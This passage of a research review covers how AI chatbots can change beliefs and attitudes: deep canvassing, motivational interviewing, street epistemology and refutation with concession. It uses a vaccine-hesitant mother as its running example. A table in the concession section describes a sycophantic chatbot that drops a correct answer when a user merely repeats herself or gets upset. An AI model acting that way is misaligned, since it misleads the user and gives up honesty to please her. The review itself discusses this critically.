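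Everyone who talked to the AI got a tailored conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tailoring from that of the conversation as a whole. The transcripts show that the tailoring often failed. GPT-4o put the most weight on fairness in about nine conversations out of ten, and appealed to both of a person's top two values in only 36 percent. People for whom it appealed to both ended up nearly 5 points warmer than people for whom it appealed to neither, after adjusting for earlier attitudes and other differences. This difference is another correlation, and it had disappeared a week later.

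Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, randomly varied the argument a chatbot made. They analysed data from 658 white, non-Latino Americans who had exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. Depending on the condition, it argued that immigrants from Latin America and other Americans are one people, that immigrants can be both Latin American and American, or that the two groups are separate and hard to reconcile. A control group talked with it about technology. The chatbot's instructions called for arguments and discouraged emotional appeals, so the study tested framing without the personal side of deep canvassing.

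Both inclusive framings made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group (*d* of about −0.3). The argument for a double identity also made people more likely to see immigrants as having one (*d* = 0.39). But neither framing increased sign-ups for news from organizations that help immigrants or clearly increased willingness to give. People who heard the "one people" argument were somewhat more willing to take action, such as signing a petition, but the overall test across the four groups was not significant.

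The argument for separateness didn't make people see immigrants as more separate than the control group did. This is mildly reassuring about the potential misuse of such chatbots, though participants had only one short conversation. The result for the "one people" argument is less secure because 65 percent of those who heard it misidentified its main point, many confusing it with the double-identity argument. The researchers relaxed their exclusion rule to keep people who made that mistake.

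### A chatbot that speaks for the other side

In deep canvassing, the canvasser mostly asks questions and lets the voter talk. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) reversed these roles in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. A chatbot played a typical supporter of the other American party, and participants had to find out what such people think.

People were more willing to have this conversation with an AI than with a person. The researchers had them choose between discussing immigration with the other side for three minutes and contemplating their own death, and adjusted the time spent contemplating death until people found the two equally unpleasant. That time was 9.7 minutes when the partner was human and 5.1 minutes when it was an AI.

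In the clearest experiment, Democrats spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a "Republican" chatbot, debating whether cats or dogs are better with another chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 29 out of 100, and the other two groups rated them 17. Pleasant conversation with an AI was therefore not enough to raise the ratings, even though an AI rater scored the cats-and-dogs chatbot as slightly more empathic than the Republican one.

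Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that information matters more here than friendliness, because the chatbots differed most in how often they contradicted stereotypes of the other party. But a chatbot debating cats and dogs had little chance to do that, so the study's design explains much of the difference. Another of their studies provides better evidence, because participants whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also warmed to it more. The chatbots themselves weren't very accurate. The "Republican" chatbot expressed less concern about the environment than real Republicans do, but Democrats' earlier beliefs about Republicans were even less accurate.

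The same paper mentions an earlier experiment in which pairs of people from opposite parties liked the other side better after describing a perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that politics is easier to discuss with an AI because nobody is there to judge. That may be right, but their participants were told to learn about the other side, which is gentler than debating it.

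In a further study of 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the Republican chatbot raised warmth by about 10 points, but a week later the difference was 1 point and not statistically significant. Even a short-lived effect could be useful if it leads people to meet. In a separate experiment, 67 percent of those who had just talked to the other side's chatbot chose to talk with a real opponent rather than contemplate death, compared with 61 percent of controls.

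These chatbots improvised a typical partisan from their training, whereas the one in *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) drew on the words of real people. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities introduced themselves and discussed life in a shared dormitory, and an AI then spoke for them in discussions among Japanese students. When it went beyond what the three had said, it had to say that it was inferring. A comparison group read the same material in a document.

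Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale in the AI groups and by 0.3 in the document groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 17 Japanese students in total. In interviews, those who read the document expressed more empathy with the Chinese students' experiences, while those who talked to the AI were more concerned with how Chinese students saw the Japanese. The AI often spoke for all three Chinese students at once, and participants found it hard to picture them as individuals. If one person's story changes attitudes, an AI that blends several people into a group view may lose the most persuasive part of what they told it.

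## Motivational interviewing: drawing out a person's own reasons

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, drawing on his work with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Counsellors now use it for smoking, diet, exercise and vaccination. It relies on the idea that people persuade themselves by talking, which did badly in the canvassing experiments. But canvassers mostly asked voters about policies that affect other people, such as immigrants, while counsellors ask clients about their own lives, where they may already have reasons to change.

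### How the method works

Motivational interviewing is meant for people who are ambivalent about changing. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, describe ambivalent smokers as people who know that smoking is bad for them but carry on because they like its effects and rarely think about the habit. They say that more than half of smokers are ambivalent in this way.

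Most listeners immediately want to correct a smoker who plays down the risks. Miller and Rollnick call this urge the righting reflex and teach counsellors to resist it. An ambivalent smoker already knows the arguments on both sides, so if the counsellor argues for quitting, the smoker is likely to answer with the arguments for smoking.

Counsellors pay attention to whether a client is arguing for or against change. Change talk is anything the client says in favour of changing, such as "I get out of breath on the stairs now." Sustain talk is anything in favour of carrying on, such as "It's the only break I get at work." A good session contains more change talk than sustain talk.

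*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists five skills that counsellors use. Counsellors ask open questions, which a client can't answer with yes or no, and affirm the client's strengths and efforts. They reflect, or say back what the client said, sometimes with a guess at what lies behind it. They summarize from time to time, and give information or advice only after asking permission.

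A chatbot using the method might write this to the mother who refuses the MMR vaccine:

> Your nephew's diagnosis came just weeks after his shot, and you'd never forgive yourself if the same thing happened to your daughter. You've thought hard about how to keep her safe. What worries you most about the vaccine? And what, if anything, worries you about her catching measles? I can also tell you what researchers found when they studied MMR and autism, if you'd like.

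The reply starts with a reflection that goes a little beyond her words, then offers an affirmation. The question about measles invites change talk, because her answer may well be a reason to vaccinate. If she accepts the offer at the end, the chatbot can give her the same facts as the blunt rebuttal and ask what she makes of them. If she declines, she leaves without hearing that the vaccine doesn't cause autism.

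### Testing the self-persuasion argument

The case against arguing with clients is a causal claim with three steps:

1. When a counsellor confronts people about a habit, they defend it.
2. Defending the habit makes them more committed to it.
3. When a counsellor draws out their reasons for changing instead, voicing those reasons makes them more committed to change.

The best-known evidence on confrontation is an experiment with 42 problem drinkers, which Miller, Benefield and Tonigan reported in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered everyone a two-session check-up on their drinking and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counsellor, a counsellor who listened and drew them out, or a waiting list. Clients resisted confrontational counsellors more. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a correlation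 of 0.65.

Despite that correlation, the two randomly assigned styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. How often a therapist confronted someone depended partly on the client as well as the assigned style, and clients who were determined to keep drinking may have provoked more confrontation. The experiment supports the claim that confrontation produces defence, but it doesn't establish that the defence led to more drinking.

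He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, made a similar comparison with two scripted chatbots. They randomly assigned 229 smokers, most of them young and only lightly dependent on nicotine, to two short sessions with one of them. One used motivational interviewing, while the other stated the risks without being asked, challenged excuses such as smoking only in social situations, and told people how to quit.

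Smokers rated the motivational chatbot as more empathic (3.6 against 2.9 on a five-point scale) and were more satisfied with the conversation. But their intention to quit was similar afterwards (6.3 and 5.9 out of 10), as was their confidence that they could resist a cigarette. An exploratory analysis found that, with the motivational chatbot, intention rose more between the two sessions. He and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, found no significant difference between a motivational chatbot and a neutral one.

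The confrontation in this experiment was mild. In interviews, some people who had talked to the confrontational chatbot described it as friendly and understanding, though a few felt coerced. Harsher confrontation might have done more damage.

It is harder to test whether defending a habit strengthens it, because researchers can't randomly assign what clients say. They can only count clients' statements and see who changes later. *The technical hypothesis of motivational interviewing* (Magill and colleagues, 2014) pooled such studies and found that clients who produced more sustain talk had worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.24). This fits the theory, but people set on drinking will probably both defend it and keep doing it, whatever the counsellor says.

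The evidence that voicing reasons for change produces change is weaker still. In the same meta-analysis, counsellors who used more of the method's techniques heard more change talk (0.26), but the amount of change talk had almost no relation to what clients did later (0.06). A combined measure of change talk and sustain talk weakly predicted outcomes (0.12). If what clients say affects their behaviour at all, avoiding arguments against change may matter more than drawing out arguments for it.

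Motivational interviewing as a whole helps people, at least compared with doing little. Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (2010). Against weak comparisons, they found a small but lasting average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Against other specific treatments, the average was 0.09, which could be due to chance. It is also unclear which part of the method helps. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* that most studies of the method's effectiveness never measured how closely the counsellors followed it.

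### Vaccine conversations in maternity wards

The trials closest to the mother's case took place in hospitals, with parents of newborn babies. Gagneur and colleagues offered mothers at a Quebec hospital a session of about 20 minutes, one or two days after the birth. They tracked the babies through the regional vaccination registry, so their results reflect actual vaccinations. At seven months, 75.9 percent of the babies whose mothers had the session were up to date, compared with 68.6 percent of those whose mothers the team had never approached.

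The researchers did not assign mothers to the two groups at random. More of the mothers in the comparison group already had children, and in the researchers' analysis, babies with older siblings were less likely to be up to date. Some of the gap would therefore probably have existed without the sessions. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences between the groups, babies in the session group were still 8 percent more likely to be up to date.

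The session also included information about the diseases, how well the vaccines work and their side effects. The comparison group got neither the information nor the interviewing, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The Quebec researchers then started a randomized trial in four maternity wards to compare the interview with an information flyer. *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec* describes the trial plan, in which the main outcome is vaccination at age three. Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) reported results from the same project in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*. Mothers were less hesitant after the interview than before, but that analysis had no comparison group.

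Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023), in *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, provide stronger evidence from two French hospitals. They randomly assigned 733 mothers to an interview with a trained midwife or a four-page leaflet. The midwives first listened without trying to correct anything, found out why each mother was hesitant, and gave her relevant information if she agreed to it.

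On a 100-point scale, hesitancy fell by 11.4 points after the interview and by 5.5 after the leaflet, so about half of the improvement happened without an interview. The interview's net effect was 5.8 points overall and nearly 10 among the most hesitant mothers, which is encouraging because they seem the most likely to be put off by a blunt rebuttal. But most mothers answered both questionnaires on the same day, and after a personal conversation with a midwife, some may have given the answers they thought she wanted.

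The study compared motivational interviewing with information in a leaflet, not with information given in person. A midwife who spent the same 10 to 30 minutes explaining the vaccines might have done equally well.

### Language models as interviewers

Language models are fairly good at motivational interviewing. Jha and colleagues took transcripts of addiction counselling and had ten models write new replies in place of nearly all the therapist's. Raters scored these replies with a standard checklist for human therapists. All ten models showed fair to good competence on 96 practice transcripts, for which an addiction psychiatrist had written the best replies she could.

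The three best models were then tested on 34 real sessions. About 39 percent of the psychiatrist's reflections were complex, meaning that they added something to what the client had said, compared with at least 96 percent of each model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7. Two other psychiatrists tried to tell human replies from AI replies in the practice transcripts and were right 56 percent of the time, less than the 67 percent they would have scored by always answering "AI".

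These scores may overstate the models' skill. The checklist doesn't count a well-timed "yeah", which Jha and colleagues note can be more helpful than a complex reflection. The psychiatrist typically used 7 words per turn in the real sessions, while the models used 27 to 46. The clients' lines also came from the original transcripts, so no client responded to anything a model wrote.

Ali and colleagues tested MIBot, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o, with 106 real smokers. Its instructions, which appear in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), include giving no advice without permission and not talking more than the client. A week after the conversation, smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10, but their readiness to quit had hardly changed. The study had no control group, and the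 researchers had mostly selected people with low confidence, whose ratings would tend to rise anyway.

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The 26 participants intended to eat better at some point but not in the next month. Each talked for about ten minutes with an ordinary version, which mostly gave information, and with a version that had instructions and examples for motivational interviewing.

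People's intention to change their diet right away rose after both conversations, but considerably more after the motivational one. In the last third of the motivational conversations, nobody argued against changing, while the ordinary chatbot's users still made 20 statements against it.

The self-persuasion argument predicts this result. But the motivational version also gave personal recommendations and asked people how their eating fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, so drawing out their reasons may not explain the whole difference. The researchers measured intention straight after a short conversation and did not check what participants went on to eat.

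### Chatbots compared with plain information

Four randomized trials tested chatbots on vaccination or cancer screening. Two used motivational interviewing: *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) and *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The other two, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) and *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested more ordinary chatbots on the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer.

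| Trial | Participants | What the comparison groups got | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, cancer screening | 915 American adults who had never had screening | One AI-written message, an expert's text, or an unrelated story | Raised intention to take a stool test more than the expert's text did, with no detectable advantage over the single message |
| Li and colleagues, COVID-19 vaccine | 177 hesitant adults in Hong Kong | Weekly links to government information | No significant effect on hesitancy, but more readiness to vaccinate (*d* = 0.52) |
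| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV vaccine | 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and Britain | Official leaflets, or nothing | Raised intention compared with nothing, but no more than the leaflets did, and the effect was gone by 45 days |
| *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents*, HPV vaccine | 2,671 parents in China | Usual care | 7.1 percent of daughters had the vaccine or an appointment, against 1.8 percent |

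The Chinese trial has the most impressive result on behaviour, but it had no group that got the same information without a chatbot. In the three trials that compared a chatbot with plain information, the chatbot had at most a modest advantage. The Hong Kong programme also included five weeks of online lessons, so its effect on readiness may not have come from the chatbot's interviewing.

The cancer-screening trial most directly tests whether a motivational conversation works better than just giving people information. People spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, with no clear gain, though the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. The chatbot was also a poor interviewer. On average, it wrote 1,226 words to each participant's 88. About 65 percent of its turns contained teaching, and only 4 percent brought out the person's values.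 Participants probably said too little to talk themselves into screening, so the result counts against this chatbot more than against motivational interviewing.

### When the disagreement is about a fact

Miller and Rollnick designed motivational interviewing for decisions about one's own behaviour. A smoker already knows that smoking is harmful and has useful reasons to quit. The counsellor's job is to get the smoker to take those reasons seriously.

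The mother has a decision like this to make, and she may be ambivalent about it, since she presumably fears measles too. Talking can help her realize that she cares more about protecting her daughter from measles than she had thought. But whether MMR causes autism is a factual question, and if she has never heard of a study that addresses it, someone has to tell her the result.

The experiments give some reason to think that people can change their intentions without changing their beliefs. Among the ambivalent dieters, intention rose while beliefs about the risks of a poor diet and the benefits of a better one stayed the same. Knowledge didn't change either, but the measure was how densely people packed ideas into a spoken answer, which would not show whether anyone had dropped a false belief. In the cancer-screening trial, participants rated 13 possible reasons for hesitating, and none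 became less important in any group than in the control group. A mother might likewise agree to the vaccine, which a public health worker could reasonably call a success, and still wrongly suspect that it caused her nephew's autism.

The warning against the righting reflex also seems less relevant to disagreements about facts. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4 Turbo argued against people's beliefs from the start, and those beliefs weakened on average. The participants had agreed to talk with an AI and had no addiction to defend. Still, if direct argument regularly made people talk themselves deeper into a false belief, the average belief should have strengthened.

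Self-persuasion could make a factual error worse. If a chatbot asks the mother to explain why she thinks MMR is dangerous, she may come up with new reasons and find them convincing. Similarly, people's views became slightly more polarized when an AI interviewer asked them to justify their opinions. Counsellors reduce this risk by choosing questions that bring out one side more than the other. The section on manipulation considers when this steering is fair.

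Some of the technique carries over to chatbots. Reflection helps a chatbot find out which reason matters to the mother, so it can address her nephew's case instead of a general fear of vaccines. Asking permission may make her more willing to listen, but a chatbot that waits for permission before saying she is wrong is less candid. It could avoid this by asking permission only to explain: "I don't think the vaccine caused his autism. Would you like to know why?" A later section covers an interview method that affirms the person and then adds a refutation.

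A chatbot can also look for ambivalence about the fact itself. Counsellors often ask a smoker who rates their confidence at 4 out of 10 why they didn't say 2, since any answer is a reason for confidence. If the mother is 80 percent sure that MMR causes autism, a chatbot can ask why she isn't 100 percent sure. Perhaps she has noticed that her nephew's older brother had the same vaccine and is fine. If she has no doubts, the chatbot will have to supply the evidence itself.

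## Street epistemology: asking how someone knows

Street epistemology is a method of asking people how they came to a belief and how reliable that way of reaching it is, without arguing about the belief itself. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what justifies a belief. Unlike motivational interviewing, the method is meant for disagreements about what is true, and practitioners use it even with people who say they have no doubts.

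The American philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced the term "street epistemology" in *A Manual for Creating Atheists* (2013). He argued that many believers treat faith as a way of knowing things, that faith is unreliable for this purpose, and that atheists should question the method rather than the belief. Practitioners such as Anthony Magnabosco filmed their conversations with strangers and put them on YouTube. Members of the Street Epistemology Facebook group collected their advice in *The Complete Street Epistemology Guide* (2015). By then, practitioners were also asking people about ghosts, alternative medicine and conspiracy theories. Boghossian and James Lindsay extended the approach to difficult disagreements of all kinds in *How to Have Impossible Conversations* (2019).

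### The questions in order

Practitioners start with small talk to build rapport and try to keep the conversation to between 5 and 15 minutes. With the mother who refuses the MMR vaccine, a chatbot might proceed like this:

1. It settles what the claim is. "Is the belief that MMR caused your nephew's autism, or that it can cause autism in children generally?" She says children generally.
2. It asks how confident she is. "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that this is true?" She says 80.
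3. It looks for her main reason. "What makes you that sure?" She mentions how soon the diagnosis followed the shot. "And if he'd been diagnosed a month before it?" She says she'd be at 30.
4. It asks whether that kind of reason could support a false belief. "Suppose the vaccine had nothing to do with autism. Would some children still get a diagnosis a few weeks after their shot?"
5. It asks what would move her. "What could you find out that would change how sure you are?"

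Step 3 includes the follow-up because people often start with a reason that sounds respectable but has little to do with their confidence. If the chatbot undermines a reason like that, she won't care. Her drop from 80 to 30 shows that the timing matters to her.

Step 4 matters most. An observation supports a belief only to the extent that it would be less likely if the belief were false. If many children would get a diagnosis soon after the shot anyway, her nephew's case should hardly raise her confidence. The blunt rebuttal included the same point about coincidence, but here she has the chance to reach it herself.

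At step 5, she might say she'd want to know whether unvaccinated children develop autism less often. A street epistemologist who only asks questions would stop there. A chatbot could go on to tell her what the studies found, and she would now have a reason to want to know.

Practitioners in the Facebook group recommend asking what would "change" someone's confidence, because "lower" suggests that the questioner wants to take the belief away. They also say "the belief" instead of "your belief", and they wait when someone falls silent and stares at the ceiling. They consider text a poor medium for these conversations because the questioner can't see confusion or discomfort, and a chatbot has the same disadvantage.

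### How it differs from similar methods

Motivational interviewing focuses on the mother's behaviour, with questions that favour one kind of answer, while street epistemology focuses on how she judges evidence. Street epistemologists are supposed to be willing to change their own minds if her reasons turn out to be good.

Boghossian took inspiration from Socrates, but street epistemology differs from the refutations in Plato's dialogues. Socrates typically asks someone to define a virtue such as courage, gets them to agree to other statements, and shows that these contradict the definition. This exposes inconsistency, but consistent beliefs can still be false. The mother might believe that MMR causes autism and that drug companies hide the proof without contradicting herself. A street epistemologist would ask how she knows. In practice the two methods overlap, and the critical essay *Against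 Street Epistemology* describes street epistemology's goal as finding incoherences in people's beliefs and convincing them of the value of scepticism.

A leading question contains the answer the questioner wants, as in "Don't you think the timing could be a coincidence?" Asking "How could we tell whether it was a coincidence?" lets her answer more freely, but a questioner who uses neutral wording can still favor a conclusion. The Facebook group advises practitioners to pick claims they find implausible and to offer to discuss their own beliefs afterwards if asked about them. The organization Street Epistemology, which now promotes the method to believers and atheists alike, admits that little can stop someone from using it to push a conclusion. A chatbot that has good evidence on MMR and only asks questions is withholding that evidence, and the section on manipulation considers whether that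 is fair.

### A chatbot that only asked questions

There is very little direct evidence for the method. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* that it had "only anecdotal support", because long conversations are expensive to test on large samples. An AI can hold such conversations cheaply, so the team built a chatbot called Chip on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their experiment is the closest there is to a controlled study of street epistemology.

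The participants were Americans who agreed with a conspiracy theory, such as that regulators are hiding natural cures for cancer, but weren't completely certain of it. One group chatted with Chip for about five minutes. It asked how they came to believe the theory, what reservations they had and how they would view contrary evidence, and it offered no facts or opinions. A second group just wrote down their reservations, and a third their reasons for believing. A fourth wrote down reservations about an ordinary claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

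Agreement fell in all four groups, and no group differed significantly from any other. Talking to the chatbot, Chip, apparently lowered agreement no more than typing into an empty text box did. On the 0-to-10 scale, agreement fell only 0.06 points more among people who had talked to Chip than among people who had thought about food, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics.

Even the overall fall in ratings may not be due to reflection. The researchers admitted only people who rated a claim at 6 or higher, and everyone then reflected on a belief, so there was no control group to show how far ratings would have fallen anyway. Ratings also did not fall among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, whom public officials would most like to reach.

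Chip was not a full test of street epistemology, because its instructions left out the method's central question, which is whether the person's reason could support a false belief. A chatbot that never supplies evidence can also miss chances to change someone's mind. In one published conversation, a participant who thought that Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered told Chip that undeniable proof would change their mind. Chip summed up this openness, gave the participant a code word for the survey and said goodbye. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to persuade people without using facts, it did far worse than the versions that used them, as a later section describes.

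### Explaining how something works

A related technique is to ask people how something works instead of how they know a claim is true. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects and natural events, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel sure they understand a zip until they have to describe what the slider does to the teeth.

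Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied this to politics in 2013. As Meyer and colleagues summarize the finding, people who had to explain how a policy they favoured would achieve its goal supported it less afterwards. An AI could use this to moderate someone's opinion without presenting any counterarguments. But Crawford and Ruscio reported in 2021 that three close replications had failed, all of them preregistered, with methods and analysis set in advance. Sloman and Vives published further support for the idea in 2022. These results are too mixed for a chatbot designer to count on the effect.

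Street epistemology also has a problem when used on factual beliefs. If a chatbot asks the mother to explain, step by step, how MMR would cause autism, she will probably get stuck. A father who rightly trusts the vaccine might get just as stuck explaining how it produces immunity. Both would learn something about the limits of their understanding, but not which of them is right.

### Making people argue a side

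If people persuade themselves better than others persuade them, an AI might do well to have them argue against their own view. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 527 Americans to argue for or against their own position on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, while a small comparison group wrote essays. Two weeks later, participants who returned did the same task on a new topic.

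The researchers expected arguing against one's own view to reduce polarization more than defending it. But immediately afterwards, people who had defended their view against the chatbot had moved further toward the other side (*d* = 0.20), and the gap between how they felt about people who agreed and disagreed with them had shrunk more (*d* = 0.21).

One likely reason is that people who defended their own view heard the case against it, while people who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend what they already believed. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly compare coming up with arguments to hearing them. It does suggest that an AI loses some of its effect when it leaves the user to make the other side's case. Arguing against their own view helped people more when the tone was collaborative than when it was combative (*d* = 0.26 for feelings toward opponents).

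Arguing against oneself may have had a delayed benefit. People who had done it with the chatbot showed a slight increase between the two sessions in their self-reported tendency to see things from other people's perspectives. However, Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the comparison group, which wrote essays, had only 10 members. Neither chatbot group changed significantly on this measure over the whole study.

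### Whether questioning builds a lasting skill

So far the evidence gives little reason to prefer questions to facts for changing a particular belief. Practitioners would answer that changing a particular belief was never their main aim. A habit of asking "Would I see this even if the claim were false?" might help the mother with the next health rumour, whereas facts about MMR won't.

AI conversations that supply the answers don't seem to build such a habit. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people in the US and Britain for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

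Participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with the AI rose by an average of 21 percentage points, but they didn't get better at the task without its help. At the start of the last session, before the AI had helped, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items they judged alone after talking with the AI, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

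Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the AI. They may be right, but nobody did the task without it, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. The finding that people did not improve is more secure.

They also looked at what the AI did in the conversations. Guiding questions correlated with better accuracy on fakes afterwards (0.29), but with slightly worse accuracy while the AI was helping (−0.18). This pattern would fit with questions making people work harder and learn more, but the evidence for it is weak because only eight of the 48 cases analysed had no guiding questions. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before each session's conversation. Rani and colleagues take that as a sign of learning over the month, but the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. Asking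 people how confident they were, the second step of street epistemology, correlated with worse accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

Two other projects tested questioning by an AI more directly. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether divisive statements were logically valid. People were better at spotting flawed logic when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it gave the explanation or when they got no feedback. This is the best evidence that questions can work better than explanations. But the questions contained information from a system that was always correct, so they were closer to a teacher's hints than to open questions. The result also applies to people who had the AI's help.

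Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built an AI tutor that asks for missing evidence, then for unstated assumptions, and refutes an argument only once the student has made it in full. It scored better than ordinary language models in conversations with simulated students and in ratings from 20 people. Those scores measure how well it taught, but not what anyone could do without it afterwards. A chatbot needs careful instructions to do this well. In their pilot study, when GPT-4o played an ordinary tutor, 53 percent of the conversations contained no explicit challenge to the student's faulty reasoning.

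Questioning may not do much better at building lasting skill, because judging a claim takes knowledge as well as good habits. The mother can't tell how often a diagnosis would follow a shot by chance unless she knows when autism usually becomes noticeable.

People can also become more doubtful without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose someone rates true claims 80 on average and false ones 70, and after a month of questioning rates them 60 and 50. They now believe fewer falsehoods, but the gap between true and false is still 10 points. This is a realistic worry because, in the experiment with Chip, people lost about as much confidence in ordinary claims about food as in conspiracy theories.

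None of these experiments randomly assigned people to an AI that asks questions or one that gives answers, then tested them without the AI weeks later. Rani and colleagues call for studies that compare the two approaches. A good study would include a group with no AI, to separate the effects of dependence on the AI from those of boredom, and would test people on both true and false claims.

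## Concession: granting what is right before saying what is wrong

A concession grants that part of the other side's view is true or reasonable. Suppose a mother refuses the MMR vaccine because her nephew was diagnosed with autism after he got it. Unlike a chatbot that only asks questions, one that concedes she is right about the timing can still tell her plainly that she is wrong about the cause.

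Some replies sound like concessions but are dishonest.

| What the chatbot does | What it might write to the mother | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants a true point | "You're right that his diagnosis came only weeks after the shot." | Yes |
| Grants that a feeling makes sense | "After watching that happen, of course you're frightened for your daughter." | Yes, because fear can be reasonable even when the belief behind it is false |
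| Grants a point it has reason to think false | "You're right that nobody has studied this properly." | No, because large studies exist |
| Gives up the correction | "You may be right. Perhaps the vaccine did cause it." | No, unless she has given it a good reason to change its answer |

Dropping the correction would be honest if the mother produced strong new evidence, but sycophantic if she only repeated herself or became upset. A later section examines sycophancy in models trained to be warm.

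Restating someone's view, as a good listener does, doesn't concede any of it. A prompt in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives a language model sample lines such as "I understand that you are concerned about the safety profile of the vaccine." The next section covers this kind of wording.

Even a true concession can mislead if the chatbot doesn't go on to answer the argument. If it agrees that the diagnosis came soon after the shot and then moves on to the dangers of measles, the mother could reasonably conclude that it has no answer to her main argument. Older research on persuasion suggests that leaving her argument unanswered is also a poor way to change her mind.

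### Answering the other side's arguments

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its position, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it and may or may not refute them. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared these kinds of messages in a 1999 meta-analysis. On topics other than advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that didn't refute them were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible.

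A likely reason is that people think of the obvious objections anyway. If a chatbot never mentions the timing of the diagnosis, the mother may suspect that it doesn't know about the problem or is avoiding it. Bringing up the timing and refuting the objection addresses that suspicion and gives her a reason to drop the objection. If the chatbot mentions the timing without refuting the objection, she hears the other side confirm her best argument, and a parent who had never thought about timing gets a new reason to worry.

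The pattern was different in advertising, where ads that admitted a drawback without refuting it were more credible than one-sided ads but no more persuasive. People probably expect advertisers to hide a product's faults, so an admission earns some trust, but the fault still counts against the product. O'Keefe also found that the audience's education and starting position made little difference to any of these results.

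This research doesn't test concession directly, since a speaker can raise an opposing argument without conceding any of it. A rebuttal can include a concession when the opposing argument starts from something true but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a chatbot can grant that the diagnosis followed the shot, then explain why that doesn't show the shot caused it.

Some objections are true. MMR can cause a fever and, rarely, a seizure from the fever, and a chatbot can't honestly deny it. It can say that measles is far more dangerous, but the admission may still make its case less persuasive. The loss is probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including one-sided against two-sided messages, and found that the average differences were small. If the choice matters so little,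 a chatbot gains little by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

### The empathetic refutational interview

Researchers in JITSUVAX, a European project on vaccine misinformation, developed a method for doctors that puts concession before refutation. *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview* (Holford, 2022) describes it as combining motivational interviewing with techniques for correcting false beliefs. Motivational interviewing alone doesn't include refuting misconceptions. According to *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, health workers had asked for training in dealing with misinformation.

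Doctors start by treating vaccination as the default, for instance by saying "Let's administer your vaccinations today." If the patient objects, the interview has four steps:

1. **Elicit the concern.** The doctor asks an open question and listens for what lies behind the answer, such as distrust of authority, a fear or a religious conviction. The researchers call this the attitude root.
2. **Affirm.** The doctor shows understanding of the concern and grants what is right in it, without endorsing the false claim.
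3. **Refute.** The doctor explains why the claim is wrong and what is true instead, in a way that doesn't attack the attitude root.
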